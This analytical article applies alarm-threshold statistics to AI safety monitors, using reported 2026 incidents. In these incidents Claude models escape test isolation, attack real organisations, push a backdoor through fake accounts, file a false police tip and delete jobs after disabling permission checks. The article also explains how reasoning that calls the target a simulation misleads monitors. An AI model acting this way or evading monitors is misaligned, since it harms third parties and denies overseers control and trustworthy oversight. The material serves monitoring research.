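Claude Code's automatic check is a live monitor. A probe scans the files and web pages that the agent reads for instructions planted by attackers. Before the agent acts, a language model reads the user's messages and the proposed command and decides whether to allow it. Anthropic hides the agent's own reasoning from this model because the agent might write a persuasive but mistaken justification. The model works in two stages. The first gives a single yes or no, and the second reasons before answering but examines only what the first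 has flagged.

Both stages read the same text except for the final instruction, which in the first stage tells the model to err on the side of blocking. The wording of that instruction therefore partly sets the monitor's threshold. NORAD knows by how many knots it has lowered a speed gate, but a developer who rewords an instruction has to rerun the monitor on cases with known answers to find out how far the threshold has moved.

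### A monitor with few alerts

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitoring system covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. Members of the safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed the alerts.

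A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read properly. But so few alerts could mean that the monitor is very good or that it misses a lot. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most one trajectory in 20,000 raised a moderate alert. At that false alarm rate, a monitor with a d′ of 3 would catch about 19% of real cases. To catch 90%, it would need a d′ of about 5.2.

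OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor misses little is that it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but employees are more likely to notice and report a deleted folder than a subtle workaround, so the monitor could catch every conspicuous case and still miss most of the others.

Anthropic's offline monitoring gives a rough idea of how rare misbehaviour is in ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings about its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses involved getting around a restriction. That limit, one in 10,000, equals the base rate in the running example. Fewer than 0.0002% of responses, or one in 500,000, showed clearly dishonest behaviour. These rates include only detected cases, so the true rates could be higher.

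At such base rates, Claude Code's check must raise far more false alarms than real ones. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and the check blocks 0.4% of safe commands and misses 17% of dangerous ones, only about one block in 50 is correct. Anthropic can accept this because most false alarms never reach a person. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. The software prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Because a false alarm does so little harm, the best threshold is lower than it would be if a person had to examine each alarm.

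The 95% confidence interval for the 17% miss rate is wide, roughly 9% to 30%, because the test had few real examples. Anthropic collected these examples from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an independent test of 128 ambiguous requests. The rate is plausibly this high because the test concentrates on unclear permissions, which are a known weakness of the classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

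### Users who approve nearly everything

Before Claude Code had an automatic check, its users were the monitor. Anthropic first reported that they approved 93% of requests, then reported 97% in an August 2026 post. It takes this high rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because nearly all the commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more telling because it shows that they do object when asked about something larger than a single command.

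Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like alarm fatigue, but it could also reflect people's tendency to miss rare targets, since each tester saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

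Adding the testers to the automatic check would have achieved little, because they caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. But they were working in a practice environment, and people working on their own projects might read more carefully because they have something to lose.

Real users have also reduced the number of permission requests they receive. By June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that automatically allowed some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests turned off. The company had set a low threshold for asking permission, and many users responded by raising it. An operator who lowers an alarm threshold may get the same result if the people who receive the alarms can switch them off.

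### Claude models inside outside systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The company added a fourth incident in September.

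All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, in which a model must break into a practice target to find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system but stopped once it identified the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done something similar in January without stopping for that reason.

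No live monitor stopped any of these runs, which each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of records afterwards. The Opus 4.6 incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

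Anthropic's first search for incidents also left out a group of records that belonged in it. That search covered roughly 141,000 records in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found the missing records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and then widened the search to 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

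Anthropic also ran the records of the first three incidents through monitors that were not in use at the time. The results are the most detailed public evidence on why a monitor would have caught or missed a real AI incident.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers used on released models | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
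| Claude Code's automatic check | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor that reads reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Caught, because the model wrote about the harm |

The cyber classifiers would have ended every session, but also any legitimate exercise of this kind. They flagged the opening instructions, which describe an attack, before Claude had done anything. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much. They score how much an action resembles hacking, which doesn't show whether the target has agreed to be hacked, so their d′ for separating targets that had agreed from those that hadn't was close to zero.

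The offline monitor, another Claude model, did badly on Mythos 5 for a different reason. It read Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the surroundings as a simulation, treated this as true and judged that nothing real was at risk. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

Getting the same improvement by lowering the threshold alone would have greatly increased false alarms. Under the equal-width normal model, raising the hit rate from 1% to 50% means lowering the threshold by 2.3 standard deviations. A monitor that had been flagging 0.4% of harmless actions would then flag 37% of them. Removing the reasoning probably raises false alarms as well, but Anthropic gives no figure for that.

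However, hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor isn't always better. In the internal research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. A developer who responded to the Mythos 5 incident by showing every monitor only the model's actions would have been more likely to miss this one.

### The UK AISI test

According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), UK AISI noticed its own incident through ordinary network security. On 28 July, its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge and found that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the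 other two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The alarm that went off here concerned network traffic rather than the agent's conduct. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do.

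Misbehaviour was also fairly common in this test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). If a monitor scored whole runs with a d′ of 3, and a miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold at that base rate would be about −0.4, which would flag nearly two-thirds of the harmless runs. In practice, someone should read every run, which is feasible for 43 runs, but the same threshold would be unworkable for millions of ordinary coding sessions.

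UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes extensive work since July to improve security, isolation and monitoring. AISI's cybersecurity tests no longer include internet access as standard. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulations and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They warn that such invalid reasons could make monitoring harder, as happened when Anthropic ran its offline monitor on the other Mythos 5 incident.

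### A false tip to the police

The third disclosure involved a weaker model and a more ordinary task. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

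The tip did set off one filter. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. They learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The filter prevented the harm, but it couldn't alert anyone to what Claude was doing because nobody had a reason to read the messages it rejected.

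Anthropic probably had no live monitor on this run, given its August admission about evaluations. The kind of monitor it built that month might not have helped much either. The new classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, but visiting websites was the task here. Its score also doesn't measure whether a model makes a false statement in a permitted form.

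Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and several other kinds of unintended action, including exploiting a basic software flaw and getting around a restriction to reach data that required payment. The company judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified the government agencies involved and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

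### New monitors instead of lower thresholds

| Incident | What monitoring did | Main change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude intrusions | No live monitor stopped them; later searches found them | Live blocking classifier, stronger isolation, wider offline monitoring |
| UK AISI test | Network security noticed data leaving | Internet access no longer standard; better isolation and monitoring |
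| False police tip | Probably no live monitor; the police site's filter marked it as spam | Internet access suspended for internal evaluations |

Turning off internet access limits what an agent can damage, whatever score a monitor gives its actions, so it is not a threshold change. It would work even if the monitor had a d′ of zero, meaning it could not tell misbehaviour from normal behaviour.

No laboratory appears to have published a change to a monitor's score cut-off after an incident, but some may have made one. Companies rarely publish these settings, and a developer can change the effective threshold by editing a sentence in the monitor's instructions. Still, the disclosed changes suit the disclosed failures, because lowering one monitor's threshold doesn't help catch misbehaviour in places nobody is monitoring.

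Adding a monitor can affect reviewers in much the same way as lowering a threshold, because either change can only add alarms. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its agents, and has asked the organisations that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards to run live monitors too. It hasn't published how many alarms these monitors raise or how many are false.

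Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the July incidents. This is the minimum to expect, because it built them in response to those incidents. A better test would measure whether the monitors catch kinds of misbehaviour their designers had not seen, and how many legitimate exercises they interrupt.

The closest published case to a threshold change involves the reviewers who check monitors' flags. AI models train on many artificial tasks, called environments, that reward success. Some have flaws that let a model earn the reward by cheating, which can teach it to cheat elsewhere. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its reviewers could check the flagged ones. In some cases, automated monitors correctly flagged a flawed environment, but a reviewer dismissed the flag as a false positive and the environment stayed in training.

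Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This lowers the reviewers' threshold for treating an environment as faulty but leaves the monitor's cut-off unchanged. Anthropic also plans to improve the monitors' precision. Both measures suit the problem, because reviewers were already struggling with their queue and more flags would only have lengthened it.

### Where the radar and hospital comparisons hold

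The arithmetic of radar alarms applies well to AI monitors because misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use, the monitors give uncertain scores, and a score built to recognise one kind of danger can be useless for another. The comparison with hospital alarms works well where people respond to the alarms, as the 1,053 testers showed. AI monitors differ from both in ways that only sometimes help the operator.

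Developers can rescore their old records quickly. A nurse can't go back to last month's patients, and NORAD has never published what its old recordings show when run through the new gates. Anthropic went back over 481 million records within weeks. Reading only the 9.2 million flagged records, at five minutes each, would have taken one person nearly 400 working years. A developer who wants to lower a threshold can therefore find out beforehand how many more alarms the lower threshold would have raised in the past year. Rescoring can't show which of those alarms are correct, so a person or another system still has to judge them.

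The flat block rate in long sessions suggests that AI reviewers don't tire, so an operator who uses them can set a lower threshold than one who depends on people. But an AI reviewer can make the same mistake thousands of times. A tired nurse who overlooks an alarm will probably notice a similar one the next day, whereas a monitor that accepts a bad argument may accept it every time. Adding a second copy of the model may not help much. If two people each miss 10% of real cases independently, only 1% of cases get past both, but two copies of one model reading the same text may miss nearly the same 10%.

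Giving the copies different information can help. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the results of individual actions without the rest of the record. They hadn't read the hours of reasoning that suggested the system wasn't real.

AI monitoring has fewer confirmed cases than hospital monitoring. Drew and colleagues could check thousands of heart alarms from a single month, whereas Anthropic's test of Claude Code had 52 real examples and its replay had three incidents. Developers make up for the shortage with simulations. Anthropic recreated the capture-the-flag incidents and found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

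Those rates are a poor guide to the base rate in real use. The simulation software was set up to provoke misbehaviour, and in every harmful run the model appeared to believe, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. A threshold chosen for these runs may be wrong for real use, where the model's reasoning could look different.

### Models that learn from their monitors

Unlike birds and clouds, people who launch spy balloons might change their behaviour when NORAD changes a filter, which is why Biden kept the new rules secret. An AI model can also change if its developer uses the monitor's output in training, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Training favours behaviour that scores better, and a model can score better by misbehaving less or by leaving less evidence.

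Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally applies to the model's written reasoning as well. The model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning the ones it takes.

In the second case, an operator who counted only the alarms from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would think the problem had shrunk. Some real cases would now get scores typical of harmless ones, so the monitor's d′ would have fallen. Lowering the threshold would recover few of them, because a shortcut that the model doesn't mention leaves little in the reasoning to score.

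In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. The company tries to avoid doing this because it could teach models to hide what they are thinking. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations and froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. When it later added a live classifier to training, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

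This danger has no real equivalent among heart monitors, because lowering an alarm threshold annoys nurses but doesn't change how patients' hearts beat. If a developer penalises a model for every alarm, a lower threshold means more penalties, including for harmless conduct, and possibly more pressure on the model to conceal what it does. The developer can avoid much of this by keeping some monitors out of training.

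Monitoring may become harder even without such accidents. UK AISI wrote in December 2026 that its pre-release tests of new models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If so, d′ will fall for monitors that developers leave unchanged, and a threshold chosen for last year's models will miss more cases.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

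Governments have begun to require developers to report serious failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

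Takáts's model of bank reporting suggests that these laws could encourage defensive reports. A developer that risks a fine for staying silent, but not for reporting too much, has a reason to report doubtful cases. Excessive reporting is less likely than it was for banks, however, because the laws apply to a handful of companies and only to critical incidents. A false tip in a spam folder would probably not count. The fine for a first violation is also small, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. And developers have to report their own failures, which is embarrassing if it becomes public, whereas banks report on their customers.

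New York's reporting duty has not yet begun, so it is too early to know whether developers will report too much. The greater risk may be that they don't look hard enough for incidents. A company can report only the incidents it finds, and a more sensitive monitor finds more of them. In Takáts's model, banks that face low fines don't pay to look for warning signs. Anthropic's search of 481 million records suggests that a company may look hard anyway, but it followed a rival's disclosure and intense public attention.

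Short deadlines can also make reports less accurate. Anthropic published its account of the first three intrusions nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. It described the intrusions as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation after concluding that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. It blamed the earlier error partly on its wish to disclose quickly. The hurried search had also missed the fourth incident.

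A quick report is useful even if the company corrects it later, because the affected organisations can start repairing the damage. But a reporting deadline can't start until the developer knows about the incident. The Philadelphia police objected to how long Anthropic took to detect the tip as well as how long it took to tell them, and only better monitoring would have detected it sooner.

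## Ways to respond to a miss

An operator who learns of a miss should first find out at which step the case was missed. Perhaps no monitor scored it, or a monitor scored it below the threshold. Perhaps a monitor raised an alarm that nobody read, or that a reviewer read and dismissed. Lowering the threshold helps only if the score was too low, and it makes unread alarms more likely because it gives reviewers more alarms to read.

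Anthropic's disclosures from 2026 include an example of each.

| What happened to the case | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor scored it | Four intrusions by Claude models during tests | Wider coverage, or removing the opportunity |
| It scored too low | The Mythos 5 intrusion, when Anthropic replayed it through an offline monitor | Better information, or a lower threshold if the score came close |
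| It raised an alarm that nobody read | Two mass deletions of computing jobs | Better filters, ranking, more reviewers |
| A reviewer dismissed the alarm | Flawed training environments | Stricter rules for dismissal, a second reader |

If reviewers dismiss correct alarms, a second person can recheck a random sample of the dismissals, which also shows how common the mistake is. Giving reviewers less to do may also help. During a month-long freeze on changes to its training environments, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

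### Cases that no monitor scored

The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in a type of traffic that its offline monitor sampled at 0.2%, according to a security blogger's reading of the company's report (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

When coverage is that low, increasing it helps far more than lowering the threshold. Suppose 10,000 of 100 million actions are harmful, and the monitor in the running example scores a random 0.2% of all actions. It scores about 20 of the harmful ones and catches 15. Lowering the threshold from 2.27 to 1.5 would catch 19, with about 11,000 more false alarms. Doubling the sample to 0.4% would catch 31, with only about 2,300 more false alarms.

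Sampling works better for long tasks. A monitor that samples 0.2% of actions has an 86% chance of checking at least one action in a task of 1,000, but only a 2% chance in a task of ten. A sampled action may also look harmless on its own.

Some gaps in monitoring leave no record of what happened. The same blog describes an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company didn't log, giving an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check.

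Removing the opportunity for a failure can be better than monitoring for it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the open connection behind the Claude intrusions to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. It also asks them to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when a task is impossible.

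### Better information

If a case scored too low, the best remedy is usually to improve how the monitor scores cases. In the running example, raising d′ from 3 to 4 lets the monitor catch 96 harmful actions instead of 77 at the same threshold, with no more false alarms.

An operator can raise d′ by adding a second source of evidence, as NORAD did when it began checking balloon-tracking websites. If two scores follow the normal model and err independently, the best combination of them has

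combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Raising d′ from 3 to 4 takes a second score with a d′ of about 2.65, assuming the two scores' errors are unrelated. A second score nearly as good as the original is hard to get, and correlated errors reduce the gain. Two scores that each have a d′ of 3 combine to 4.24 if their errors are unrelated, but to only 3.46 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the errors are identical, the second score adds nothing.

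Some misses happen because the monitor lacks a simple fact. Anthropic's cyber classifiers could recognise hacking but couldn't tell whether the target had agreed to it. The company now asks testers to give their monitors the targets and actions each exercise allows. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). A model can treat a claim as mistaken, but disobeying an instruction is a clear violation that the monitor can report.

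### A second stage

A more thorough check is often too slow or expensive to run on every case, but an operator can reserve it for cases that a cheap monitor has flagged.

Suppose the cheap monitor uses the lower threshold of 1.5 and flags 93 harmful actions and 66,800 harmless ones. A second monitor, also with a d′ of 3, then examines the flagged actions, using a threshold that removes 95% of the false alarms. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the second keeps 91% of the flagged harmful actions.

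| Set-up | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, threshold 2.27 | 77 | 11,700 |
| Two monitors with independent errors | 85 | 3,300 |
| Two monitors with identical errors | 61 | 3,300 |

If the two monitors' errors are independent, reviewers get more real cases and fewer than a third as many false alarms. If reviewers can still examine 12,000 alarms, the second monitor can be more lenient and pass about 92 harmful actions on to them. But if the second monitor makes exactly the same errors as the first, using it to remove 95% of the false alarms has the same effect as raising the first monitor's threshold to about 2.71.

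A second monitor that reads only what the first one flags can't recover a case the first one missed, and it can discard cases the first one caught. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an AI monitor that flags about 1% of the internal traffic it reads. A second stage removes 95% of those flags, and a summarising tool then picks about 30 transcripts a week for a researcher. The first stage flagged two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focuses on routes to catastrophe.

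A lower threshold in the first stage wouldn't have helped with either incident. Anthropic could have found such losses by testing the second stage more thoroughly, but it regularly changed the filters without checking how many real cases the changes removed.

Ranking alarms by score is simpler and, as the earlier calculation showed, keeps the strongest cases near the top as the queue grows. The score still has to reflect what the operator cares about, because a ranking based on catastrophic risk would probably have put the deleted jobs near the bottom too.

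### Trying a threshold on old records

An operator who tries a new threshold on stored scores can count the extra alarms and have reviewers read a random sample of them. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 2.27 to 1.5 would add about 55,100 alarms, of which 16 or 17 would be real. A sample of 300 would have only about a 9% chance of containing a real case. Reviewers who found none would therefore learn almost nothing about the benefit of the change, though they would know quite accurately how many alarms it would add.

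Rescoring can also cover a period when a monitor was switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The same setting disabled the logging of flags, so nobody noticed that the flags had stopped. About 50,000 people had access.

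Anthropic later used another AI model to search the stored conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the flagged conversations, but it doesn't show how many harmful ones the search missed. Measuring that would require a sample of unflagged conversations or a test with known cases.

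Rescoring depends on keeping records. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks whose individual requests look harmless. Customers who had chosen to have nothing stored would lose that option.

### Planting known cases

Unlike rescoring, planting test cases shows an operator where harmful cases get lost, before a real one does damage. The operator inserts cases known to be harmful into the ordinary stream without telling the reviewers, then counts how many the monitor flags, how many reach a reviewer and how many the reviewer confirms.

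Planting known cases also gives an estimate of how many real cases were missed without anyone reporting them. If reviewers confirm 70 of 100 planted cases and 70 real ones in the same period, there were probably about 100 real cases, of which reviewers missed about 30. With 100 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 60% to 79%.

Anthropic planted five transcripts in a day's traffic, all from an exercise in which staff played the attacker. Its two-stage system surfaced four of them. With so few cases, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

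The result also depends on who writes the planted cases. A staff member from METR, the independent evaluator, spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitors. The current monitor stopped roughly three-quarters of the medium-effort strategies but caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. When AI models wrote the attacks, it caught 14 of 15. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to exploit the worst weaknesses unless someone tells them how. That may be right for now, but a detection rate from easy cases is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch a model that has found the best strategy.

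The length of a planted case also affects how likely the monitor is to catch it. On one difficult benchmark, the monitor's detection rate fell from 87% to 63% when 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of harmless material came first. Short planted cases would therefore overstate how well the monitor works on long tasks.

Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert, since people miss fewer targets when targets are less rare. Adding 100 planted cases to the example's 11,800 alarms would raise the share of real or planted cases from one in 150 to about one in 67. The operator has to make sure that a planted case can't cause a real response, such as a call to the police.

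### A budget for alarms

Calculating the best threshold requires a figure for how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and people may not agree on one after a frightening incident. With an alarm budget, the operator instead decides how many false alarms it can handle and sets the lowest threshold that keeps them within that limit.

The Neyman–Pearson approach minimises one kind of error while keeping the other below a chosen cap. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) contrasts it with cost-weighted methods, which require a cost for each kind of error and don't guarantee that either stays below a particular cap.

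If reviewers in the running example can examine 12,000 alarms per million actions, that budget sets the threshold at about 2.26, almost the same as the old one. A public miss doesn't change the budget, so the threshold stays where it is. Anyone who wants to lower it to 1.5 knows beforehand that they have to find about 4,600 more hours of review per million actions, at five minutes an alarm.

With a fixed review budget, the share of harmful actions caught can also fall without anyone noticing. If the AI system takes ten million actions instead of one million and the number of reviewers stays the same, the threshold has to rise to about 3.05. The share caught then falls from 77% to 48%, although nobody has decided to accept more misses.

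An operator who picks the threshold that would have produced the permitted false alarm rate in past data may still exceed the cap. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets with a cap of 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had an actual false alarm rate below the cap, because a threshold that exactly fits one sample is about as likely to be too low as too high.

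Their method leaves a margin. It ranks the scores of n harmless cases that the operator didn't use to build the monitor, and considers placing the threshold at the kth lowest. The chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds the cap α is then at most

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The operator uses the smallest k that makes this chance acceptable, such as 5%. With 1,000 harmless cases and a cap of 5%, only 38 may score above the threshold, rather than the 50 the obvious method allows. The guarantee assumes future harmless cases resemble the old ones, so it fails if ordinary traffic changes.

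The same method can cap the miss rate. Tong and colleagues give the example of cancer diagnosis, where telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy is the worse error. A developer alarmed by a miss might prefer to cap misses, but would need at least 59 real cases to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. Anthropic's test of Claude Code's automatic check had only 52.

A budget does not adjust for how common harmful actions are. If they really become ten times as common, the best threshold falls to 1.5, but the budget keeps the threshold in use near 2.26. The operator should reconsider the budget when good evidence about the base rate or the harm changes.

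### Expiry dates and published error rates

Meta's emergency thresholds were still in place 65 days after the attack that prompted them, which shows why a temporary setting needs an expiry date. When operators lower a threshold in an emergency, they can record the old setting, the reason for the change and the number of extra real cases they expect to catch, which is about 16 per million actions in the running example. If reviewers read all the extra alarms from the first million actions and find only two real cases, the operators have a good reason to raise the threshold again.

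The old setting could return automatically on the expiry date, but this is risky if the danger hasn't passed. For a monitor that guards against severe harm, it's safer to make a named person decide by that date whether to restore the old setting.

If no specific finding justified a precautionary threshold, it's unclear what finding would justify removing it. Anthropic's risk estimate has the same problem. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", while saying that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web describes the increase as a response to uncertainty rather than new evidence.

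Operators can also publish false alarms alongside misses, because each figure is hard to interpret without the other. While Mythos Preview was in internal use, Anthropic replaced a monitor that answered immediately with one that reasoned before answering. The share of internal traffic flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. Anthropic published these figures with detection rates on several tests, so readers can estimate d′ before and after the change.

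| Test | Caught before | Caught after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-LinuxBench | 70% | 93% | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| SHADE-Arena, without extended thinking | 89% | 94% | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| MonitorBench Hard | 90% | 87% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

These estimates treat all the flagged traffic as harmless and assume normal curves of equal width. They are rough because two of the tests had only 69 and 20 cases. The new monitor still seems to have improved on the first test, but its gain on SHADE-Arena is about what a lower threshold would have produced. Readers who saw only the detection rates would have thought the monitor had improved on both.

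### Deming's funnel

Some misses require no change. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, known for his work on manufacturing quality, used a marble and a funnel to demonstrate the danger of correcting every error.

The Deming Institute describes an experiment in which someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to make it stop as close as possible to a target. The marble stops in a slightly different place each time, even if the funnel stays still. A natural response is to compensate by moving the funnel after each drop. If the marble stops three centimetres left of the target, the person moves the funnel three centimetres right.

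Suppose the random scatter on drop k is e(k), with variance σ². If the funnel stays over the target, the error on each drop is just e(k). If the person corrects after every drop, the correction cancels the funnel's previous displacement and adds the latest scatter in the opposite direction. The next error is then

e(k + 1) − e(k)

The two scatters are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ², twice what the variance would have been if the person had left the funnel alone. Quality America therefore calls leaving the funnel alone the best rule for a stable process.

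Another of Deming's rules is to put the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped. The errors then add up, so after k drops the variance is kσ². Operators do something similar if they treat each emergency threshold as the new normal and adjust from there.

In the running example, the monitor misses about 23 harmful actions per million on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.8, so missing 28 in one period would be an ordinary fluctuation. An operator who compensated by aiming for 18 in the next period would lower the threshold from 2.27 to about 2.08 and raise false alarms from 11,700 to about 18,500. The University of Alberta calls this kind of harmful reaction to chance events tampering.

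A control chart can help operators avoid overreacting to ordinary variation in the number of misses. They plot the number of misses in each period and look for a special cause only when the count falls outside set limits, often three standard deviations either side of the average. With an average of 23 misses and a standard deviation of about 4.8, the limits would be about 9 and 37. Most operators don't know how many cases they miss, so they would have to plot the results of planted test cases instead.

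The funnel's marble misses on every side, so the corrections balance out over time. A monitor's operators are more likely to keep moving the threshold down, because the public hears about periods with unusually many misses but not about periods with unusually few.

Deming's lesson also applies only while the process is stable. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, points out that stable processes are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. If someone bumps the table, the next marbles will all land to one side, and it makes sense to move the funnel. A new AI model or a new kind of attack can change a monitor's job in the same way. A miss that scored far below the threshold is much stronger evidence of such a change than one that scored just below it.

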